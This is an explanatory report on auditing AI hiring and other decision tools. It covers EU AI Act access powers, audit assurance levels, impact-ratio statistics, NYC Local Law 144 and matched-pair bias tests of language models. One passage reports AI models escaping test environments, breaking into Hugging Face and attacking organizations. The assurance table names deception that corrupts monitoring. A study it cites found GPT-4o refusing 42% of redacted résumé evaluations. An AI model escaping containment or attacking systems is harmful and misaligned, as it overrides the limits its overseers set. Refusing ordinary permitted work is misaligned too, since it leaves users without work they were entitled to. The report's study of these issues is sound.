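EU law now allows very deep access to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate such a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal.

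The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. Under Article 2, the Commission can ask for:

- access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model;
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it;
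- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and potentially more.

The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also specify minimum speed and capacity, which addresses query limits. It may order the provider to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't learn the tests and prepare for them.

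The main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A provider could plausibly object to a demand for a model's weights if the Commission only wanted to know whether it answers a certain type of question.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can invite applications and keep a standing list, appoint members of the act's scientific panel directly, or use an ordinary procurement procedure. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier evaluation for the Commission, and contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect business secrets and maintain proper information security. The provider can object if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if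 there is serious doubt about an expert's independence or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

The rule on contracts may be awkward to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so under individually negotiated contracts. Many of the people with the most practice at examining leading models will therefore have a recent contract to declare. The regulation makes such a contract a factor to weigh but does not automatically exclude people who have one, so the Commission has some room to hire experienced examiners.

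### Powers on paper and people to use them

By Stan's count, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect in August. Two months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

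On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

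More pointed requests followed two incidents in the summer. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices.

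Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It is unclear how far the act applies, since it exempts research and, in general, testing before release, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

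Four months after gaining the power to demand weights, the Commission was still relying on the two companies' own accounts in its most prominent case. Uuk describes an open letter in which NGOs and researchers ask the Commission to move on to evaluations, and to build the capacity to check what providers report about their computing use and test results. A unit of about 40 people can't examine many models in depth by itself. Unless it grows quickly, the outside experts will probably determine how much the Commission can use Article 2.

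### Narrower powers over high-risk systems

National authorities that supervise high-risk systems have less access. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the provider must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can see the source code only on a reasoned request. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements for high-risk systems, and testing based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention weights.

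These conditions suit the screening tool poorly. The vendor may have little training data, because it rents a model that someone else trained. Its source code is probably short and might be the most informative thing it owns, especially if it contains the instructions that tell the model how to judge a résumé. An authority would do well to insist that those instructions belong in the technical documentation, which it can see without meeting the extra conditions. It could hardly show before December 2027 that it needed the code to check compliance with the high-risk requirements, because they don't apply to recruitment until then.

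The authority has to get information about the underlying model another way. Under the original text of Article 75, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, an authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the general-purpose model inside. The office then has 30 days to pass on whatever information it considers relevant. The authority investigating the hiring tool would depend on the judgment of an office that is already short of staff. Bodies that enforce equality law can ask the authority to organize technical testing if the documents don't settle whether discrimination occurred.

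### Grading how much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. For each level, they specify how much access auditors get, how long the audit lasts, and what it could still miss. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
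|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals, sample logs and staff interviews; at least several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
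| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring; several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections; continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

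On this scale, Article 2 lets the Commission demand roughly the model access of AAL-3, but its staff could hardly sustain several years of continuous monitoring at even a few companies. The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that audits at each level catch what the table implies. For now, they are useful because auditors who use them have to state what they took on trust. A regulator should not accept "we found no problem in three weeks of queries" as proof that a model is safe.

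Deep access is also of little use if the auditor examines the wrong system or version. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, or test a configuration that differs from the one customers use. The vendor could give an auditor excellent access to its newest version while the employer was still running last year's.

### Choosing the least access that could refute the claim

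A sensible rule is to demand the least access that would probably let the auditor catch a false claim. To work out what that is, the auditor supposes that the claim is false, identifies the evidence that would then exist, and requests it from whichever company holds it. If that company could alter the evidence without being noticed, the auditor also needs a second source.

An auditor can check the claim that women's selection rate is within five percentage points of men's in every job category against the employer's records of applicants and scores, which will show any larger gap. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, because the claim is about results. But the employer could leave out inconvenient applications, so the auditor should compare its records with the vendor's logs.

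Black-box access is enough to test the claim that a résumé gets the same score under a man's name as under a woman's, provided the auditor can submit enough résumés to the exact version of the system the employer uses. The vendor's records can confirm which version that is.

An auditor testing the claim that no hidden instruction can raise a score would also start by querying the tool. One success that others can reproduce refutes the claim, and the auditor can stop there. If every attempt fails, the auditor could develop gradient-based attacks on an openly available model and try them on the tool. Seeking access to the AI developer's model would make sense only if the stakes justified a still stronger search.

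Checking a claim that the tool makes no use of sex, even through proxies, may require more access. A test with matched résumés could refute the claim, but even if the tool passed, many proxies would remain unexamined. The auditor would then want the vendor's instructions and data, and might eventually ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model.

The vendor may refuse some of these requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. If the vendor withholds its logs without good reason, the auditor should report that the vendor's claim about selection rates is unsupported, even if the figures it supplied look fine.

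## Measuring outcomes across groups in real decisions

The most direct check for indirect discrimination is to compare the outcomes of a tool's past decisions across groups. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but it is harder to decide which records to include, which applicants to compare, and what to do when an applicant's race is unknown.

### From decision records to an impact ratio

For the hiring tool, the procedure has six steps:

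1. Obtain the record of every application in a fixed period, with the job, the date, the version of the tool and the score. The records must include the people the tool rejected.
2. Attach each applicant's sex, race or other protected trait, preferably from what applicants reported about themselves.
3. Compute each group's selection rate: the number who scored 70 or more, divided by the number who applied.
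4. Divide each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.
5. Test whether chance could explain the gap.
6. Compare applicants who are alike in the factors that the employer may lawfully consider.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and 150 men and 72 women score the 70 or more needed to advance. The selection rates are 25% and 18%, so the impact ratio is 0.72. For the rates to be equal, another 28 women would have to advance.

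Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard significance test for two selection rates. It combines both groups to get an overall rate, p, and then divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

p = (150 + 72)/(600 + 400) = 0.222

z = (0.25 − 0.18)/√(0.222 × 0.778 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.6

If the tool selected men and women at the same underlying rate, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so 1.96 is the usual cut-off. A value at least as far from zero as 2.6 would occur less than 1% of the time.

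Now suppose only 60 men and 40 women apply, and 15 men and 7 women get through. The impact ratio is 0.70, slightly worse than before, but z is only about 0.9. One more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8. The auditor can't conclude either that the tool disadvantages women or that it is fair. The best remedy is usually more data, for example from a longer period.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty as a range of ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.93 for the 1,000 applicants, and from about 0.31 to 1.56 for the 100.

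*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports such intervals for several language models that scored about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.774 ± 0.071 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.809 ± 0.040 with Deepseek R1. Both intervals include 0.8, so this experiment can't establish whether either model falls above or below it. The researchers had removed names and contact details from the résumés, which suggests that hiding names is not enough to prevent racial gaps. They work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own model had by far the highest ratio in the comparison, 0.957, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

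### The four-fifths rule and its limits

The 0.8 figure comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, agencies will generally treat a selection rate "less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate" as evidence of adverse impact (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called this "merely a rule of thumb". Like other fairness metrics, the ratio can prompt an investigation but can't establish whether the procedure is lawful.

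The rule ignores sample size, so an auditor who relies on it alone would treat the 100 applicants and the 1,000 as equally worrying. It can also miss a real gap. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but z is above 11. Bommasani and colleagues therefore look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Requiring both is a good way to avoid false alarms, but this tool would still pass. A regulator that wants to catch widespread moderate disadvantage should also look at the number of people affected, here 800 women.

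The rule is also lenient toward tools that let most people through. If 90% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is 0.89, but women are rejected twice as often as men. The same problem appeared in the *Seymour-Smith* case.

Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. If all three applicants from a small group get through, their 100% selection rate becomes the benchmark for every other group. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits of hiring tools and found that 54% reported at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The auditors had interpreted the rules differently, often disagreeing about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

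The legal basis for the rule has also become less secure. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 Trump administration executive order called liability for disparate impact into question, and that the order's effect on employment law was still unclear when they wrote.

### Comparing applicants who are alike

A significant gap might still have a lawful explanation. Suppose the job requires work with electrical equipment, and a safety certificate is a real advantage. The auditor can split the 1,000 applicants by whether they have one:

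| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Without certificate | 30 of 300 (10%) | 32 of 300 (10.7%) |
| All applicants | 150 of 600 (25%) | 72 of 400 (18%) |

Among applicants with the same certificate status, the gap disappears. Men did better overall because half of them had the certificate, compared with a quarter of the women. The dispute is then about whether the employer is justified in giving the certificate so much weight.

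With many factors, splitting applicants this way soon leaves too few people in each cell. Auditors then usually turn to regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For a yes-or-no decision, the usual form is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × woman + c × certificate + d × years of experience

where p is the applicant's chance of selection and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If b is clearly below zero, women do worse than men who have the same certificate status and experience.

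The choice of controls matters as much here as it does for conditional demographic disparity, because controlling for career breaks could again hide a disadvantage to women. An auditor should report the gap before and after adding controls and explain why each control is a legitimate reason to prefer one applicant over another. Regulators shouldn't require the gap before controls to be zero, but they need to see it to tell what the controls removed.

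### How pooling hides a gap

Auditors can also miss disparities by combining jobs that they should examine separately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. In accounting, the tool selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. In the warehouse, it selects 20% of the men and 40% of the women. Each sex has 60 selections in 200 applications, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, even though the ratio in each job is 0.5.

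Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in the Berkeley admissions figures, so an auditor can't assume that a pooled figure errs in any particular direction.

The Stanford-led study by Bommasani and colleagues, presented in June 2026, found hidden gaps on a large scale. The team obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, then used it to recommend applicants or advise against them. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

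Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and the vendor's researchers had earlier reported similarly reassuring figures. But when the team analyzed each position separately, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. The same was true of 47 of 883 positions for Asian applicants.

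These counts include a correction for the number of tests. When an auditor tests hundreds of positions at the 5% level, some will look significant by chance. The correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions. Without it, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) mistakenly gives the 25.9% figure as a share of applicants. The two shares differ because a person can apply more than once. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced.

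Bommasani and colleagues also found harm that no audit of a single employer could reveal. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and the share of applicants rejected by every firm was close to what independent decisions would produce. When many employers use one vendor, a regulator needs the vendor's records to see whether every employer is rejecting the same people.

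The agreement with pymetrics gave the company no right to edit or veto the research, which makes the findings more credible than most studies of a vendor's product. But the findings cover only one vendor, and a tool that scores how applicants play games may behave differently from one that scores résumés. The researchers couldn't measure whether the models picked good employees. They also couldn't tell whether an alternative with a smaller gap would have served the employers as well, which matters for deciding whether a disadvantage is lawful.

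### When applicants' race is unknown

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues left these applicants out rather than guess their race, and expect that this made them undercount the positions with adverse impact.

An auditor can at least calculate how much the missing data could affect the result. Suppose that, in addition to the 600 men and 400 women, another 100 people applied for the job but did not give their sex. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate would be 72/500, or 14.4%, if none of them were selected, and 172/500, or 34.4%, if all of them were. With the men's rate held at 25%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.38.

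Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits of hiring tools. Of these audits, 83% lacked data on race or sex for some applicants. Where the audits disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This calculation is deliberately extreme because it assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough to cast doubt on a reported ratio above 0.8.

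The main alternative in the United States is to infer race from a person's name and address. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname and adjusts them for the makeup of the neighborhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | area)/P(race)

For simplicity, imagine a country with only two groups, where 15% of people are Black and 85% are white. An applicant lives in an area that is 60% Black and has a surname shared by people who are 30% Black. The weight for Black is 0.30 × 0.60/0.15 = 1.2, and the weight for white is 0.70 × 0.40/0.85 ≈ 0.33. The applicant's estimated probability of being Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.33), or about 78%.

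The formula assumes that among people of the same race, a surname gives no further information about where someone lives. This is only roughly true. BISG is also poor at distinguishing Black from white Americans, who share many surnames, and it can be inaccurate for people who change their name on marriage or live in mixed neighborhoods.

Such errors can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If a quarter of the people the auditor places in each group belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to who gets selected, the auditor will measure rates of 55% and 45%. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

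Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the auditor counts people as Black only when the estimated probability exceeds 80%, the sample will mostly come from heavily Black neighborhoods. If people there have lower incomes than Black people elsewhere, a lender's approval rate for Black applicants will look lower than it is. Weighting people by these probabilities keeps the uncertain cases but doesn't remove this bias. The safest check is to collect self-reported race from a sample and measure how often the estimates are wrong, separately for approved applicants and those who were not.

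Colorado's insurance regulator accepted these errors because it could not test otherwise. A 2021 state law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The regulator's early proposals dealt with how insurers manage their models, an approach that O'Shaughnessy compares to federal guidance for banks. In September 2023, the regulator published a draft rule for life insurers that focused on outcomes.

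The draft told insurers to estimate race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, then run regressions to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones. Insurers would have to run further tests to find which data caused a difference if approval rates differed by a statistically significant five percentage points or more, or if the price per $1,000 of cover differed by 5% or more.

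Requiring a gap to be both statistically significant and above a minimum size is sensible for large insurers, where even a trivial gap can be significant. But a five-point minimum is lenient when most people are approved. An insurer that approved 94% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants would need no further tests, even though it rejected Black applicants about 1.7 times as often. Errors in BISG's race estimates would tend to shrink some measured gaps, so a regulator that relies on BISG has a reason to set a stricter threshold than it would with self-reported race.

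### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to report impact ratios for the automated tools they use to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor review the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use it.

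The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss a disparity at the threshold the employer uses. In the hiring example, half the men and half the women might score above the median, for a ratio of 1, while 18% of women and 25% of men reach the employer's threshold of 70.

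The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They may also combine data from many employers and jobs. Bommasani and colleagues criticize this because it can produce the same false reassurance they found at pymetrics. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave many of the decisions about access, evidence and interpretation to the auditor.

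The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The tool in the hiring example would be covered, since a score below 70 decides the outcome by itself. But another employer using the same tool could say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and conclude that the law doesn't apply.

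This discretion made compliance almost impossible to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or simply not using a covered tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

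Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but it is hard to treat these audits as representative. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining would be rational, because the fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for much more. Still, *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers hid bad results.

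Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to fall below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

Their collection also shows how little some audits measured. The law allows test data when there are too few real decisions for a statistically significant audit, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit doesn't measure how the tool treats real people. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, published audits with identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because the audits drew on the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

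The city did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. In addition, 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools never reached the department.

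Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department enforcing the law had also made little use of the city's technology office, which could have helped it read the audits. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

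The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer review of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Relying on complaints can miss violations because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone that the employer should have published an audit.

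By November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale told companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. More inspections could get more employers to publish audits. To make the audits informative, the city would also have to require results for each job, at the threshold the employer uses.

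### Two investigations with full data

Public authorities can sometimes get far better data than published audits contain. In November 2019, a software entrepreneur complained that Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences, and New York State's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

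The department analyzed the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its March 2021 report found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The department also examined individual complaints, and the bank could explain those decisions by factors such as income, debt and credit history. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit records, for instance if one is only an authorized user of the other's card.

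The complaints justified an investigation, but they could not show how the bank treated women in general, as the full data could. The finding still depends on treating credit history as a lawful factor. If women have thinner credit records because their husbands held the family's accounts, a regression that controls for credit history will not count that disadvantage as discrimination by the bank. The department described the inquiry as a reminder that access to credit remained unequal.

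In the Netherlands, an investigation with complete data found the opposite. Students there receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 the education agency DUO used an algorithm to help decide whose living arrangements to check. It gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. The algorithm did not use ethnic origin, and DUO held no data on it. In 2023, Dutch journalists reported that students accused of fraud very often had a migration background.

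The nonprofit Algorithm Audit tested this with help from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which has records of where residents and their parents were born. The office could match students to those records and release only totals for each group, so DUO never had to learn any student's origin. The analysis covered more than 250,000 students. Those with a non-European migration background were more likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high risk score and to be selected for a check.

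DUO had a plausible reason for using distance, since a student who lives near their parents can more easily pretend to have moved out. But its fraud records were weak evidence for the algorithm, because the agency could find fraud only among the students it checked. To learn whether students rated high-risk cheated more often, it would have needed to check a random sample of all students. The government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologized in March 2024, and later set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

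European regulators could use the same arrangement for a hiring tool. An employer would send the applicants' identities and scores to the statistics office, which would return the number of people from each group who scored above and below 70 for each job. The law would have to permit the match, and people in small groups would need protection from being identified. But the regulator would get counts based on measured group membership for nearly all resident applicants, without the errors of BISG, and the employer would not have to build a database of its applicants' origins.

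## Testing from outside with matched inputs

The Dutch arrangement works only if the organization under investigation hands over its records. An auditor without records can invent applicants instead. In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected trait, such as the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name, and compares the outputs. Because the auditor chooses the trait, nobody needs to know the sex or race of real applicants.

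Social scientists first used the method on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Applicants with Black-sounding names received fewer callbacks than similarly qualified applicants with white-sounding names. Experimenters usually have to send recruiters résumés that are comparable but not identical, because a recruiter would probably notice the same résumé arriving twice. When they test a tool that scores each application separately, they can submit the same text under both names.

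### How to run the test

For the hiring tool, the test has five steps:

1. Choose the signal. Names are the usual choice. Several names per group are better than one, because a single name may have associations of its own.
2. Build the pairs. Take résumés of varied quality and change only the signal. An email address that still contains the old name would spoil the pair.
3. Randomize the order. If the man's version always goes first, an update to the tool halfway through could look like bias. When a tool ranks applicants side by side, the auditor should also shuffle their positions, because a language model may favor whoever comes first.
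4. Repeat the runs. A language model can give the same résumé different scores on different occasions, so the auditor should submit each version several times and average the scores.
5. Estimate the average difference within pairs, and its uncertainty.

For each pair, let d be the score under the woman's name minus the score under the man's name. If n pairs have a mean difference d̄ and the differences have a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

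d̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n

Suppose the auditor tests 400 résumés, the women's versions score 1.2 points lower on average, and s is 8 points. The interval runs from −2.0 to −0.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose instead that the auditor had sent 400 résumés with women's names and 400 different ones with men's names, and the standard deviation of scores within each group was 15 points. The same gap would have an interval from −3.3 to 0.9, and the auditor could conclude very little.

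The formula assumes 400 separate résumés. Testing 40 résumés under ten pairs of names also produces 400 pairs, but one peculiar résumé can distort the results of ten pairs. A simple remedy is to average the ten differences for each résumé and treat the 40 averages as the data.

### A test of five models in Japan

Several studies with Western résumés have found that language models tend to favor women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same happens in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial positions.

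The researchers took 60 real, anonymized résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had a language model rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They tested each finance résumé for the jobs of finance manager and secretary, and each healthcare résumé for the jobs of doctor and nurse. To signal sex, they used 12 pairs of first names with endings that strongly suggest a boy or a girl, matched by how common the names were. Every applicant had the surname Sato.

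Five models scored each version from 1 to 10 under three conditions. In the first, the name was visible and the prompt included no special instruction. In the second, the prompt included an instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely. In the third, a filter replaced the name with a placeholder. The test made 43,200 calls to the models (60 résumés × 2 jobs × 24 names × 5 models × 3 conditions).

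With the name visible and no special instruction, the women's versions scored 0.162 points higher on average (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). They also scored 0.141 points higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit". The bias was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and weaker in DeepSeek-V3. The result for Llama 3.3 70B in this condition was compatible with no bias, although the paper's abstract refers to a significant bias across all five models.

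The neutrality instruction made no meaningful difference. It reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, and the interval around that estimate included zero. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better. But a vendor that responds to a finding of bias by adding such an instruction to its prompt should have to run the test again. Other researchers have found that realistic hiring details can bring a bias back.

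Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. The researchers conclude that effective mitigation has to deal with the name, but this result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two versions differed only in the name and the gap had to disappear once they were identical. Real résumés contain other clues, such as a women's college or a period of maternity leave, and Anzenberg and colleagues found racial gaps in résumés without names. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications.

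The redacted résumés show why repeated runs matter. Even with the models' randomness set to zero, 17% of the identical pairs received different scores. The researchers ran each version only once. Such noise is unlikely to explain the overall gap, which is averaged over thousands of pairs, but it makes one applicant's pair of scores weak evidence for a regulator.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow as a guide to other names or models, because the statistical analysis allowed average scores to vary between résumés, models and name pairs, but not the size of the gender gap. Newer models have also replaced several of those in the study. The procedure remains useful, and a regulator could repeat it on a current tool at modest cost.

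A bias in favor of women is also a legal problem, since bans on sex discrimination protect men too. Scoring people differently solely because of a name that signals their sex looks more like direct than indirect discrimination.

### What the test cannot show

A name can signal class, age or foreign origin as well as sex or race. In the United States, some names common among Black families may also suggest a poorer background, so a lower score could reflect prejudice about class. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) used names from eight locales, including Zulu and Twi names. A tool that gave these names lower scores might be reacting to apparent foreignness and still treat Black Americans well. The Japanese names came from records of children born between 2008 and 2022, the oldest of whom were about 18 when the study appeared and generally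 too young to be experienced finance managers.

Using many names and asking people what they associate with each one reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The ambiguity matters more for explaining a gap than for deciding whether to investigate it. If a tool penalizes names common among Black applicants because it associates those names with poverty, it still puts Black applicants at a disadvantage.

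An audit may also test a tool differently from how the employer uses it. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of evaluating résumés. When GPT-4o-mini scored résumés individually, average scores for different racial groups were within a few hundredths of a point of the score for the original résumés. When it ranked five résumés against each other, it tended to place those with Black signals near the top and those with Native American signals near the bottom. The ranking test used different underlying résumés for each group, so it was not a strict matched-pair test. Even so, an auditor should be reluctant to apply results from a scoring test to a tool that ranks.

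Statistical choices can also make two studies appear to disagree. Iso and colleagues tested 12 models on 32,000 combinations of jobs and altered résumés and found no clear gender bias in GPT-4o, the model with the strongest bias in the Japanese study. The studies used different languages and résumés, but the analysis may also have contributed to the different results. Iso and colleagues used a form of regression that sets small effects to zero, so they could have missed a gap of 0.16 points on their ten-point scale.

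A difference in scores is also not yet a difference in hiring. For the tool in the hiring example, a gap of 1.2 points changes nothing for a résumé that scores about 30 or 95. The auditor should therefore also count the pairs that fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 70. Suppose that in 24 of the 400 pairs only the man's version reaches 70, and in 10 pairs only the woman's version does. If the name made no difference, these 34 pairs would split about evenly. The usual test statistic is

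z = (24 − 10)/√34 ≈ 2.4

which is above the cut-off of 1.96. In this sample, a man's name raises the chance of passing by 3.5 percentage points. The effect on real applicants depends on how many of them have scores near 70 and what recruiters do next.

Passing the test doesn't clear a tool either, because the tool may still rely on proxies. Auditors can test a suspected proxy, such as a career break, by changing only that detail. Iso and colleagues swapped the names of schools and found more bias related to education than to sex or race. Education bias affected 40% of occupations for Llama 3.1. But an employer may have a legitimate reason to care where someone studied, so a gap between schools needs more legal analysis than a gap between names.

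### Facebook's job advertisements

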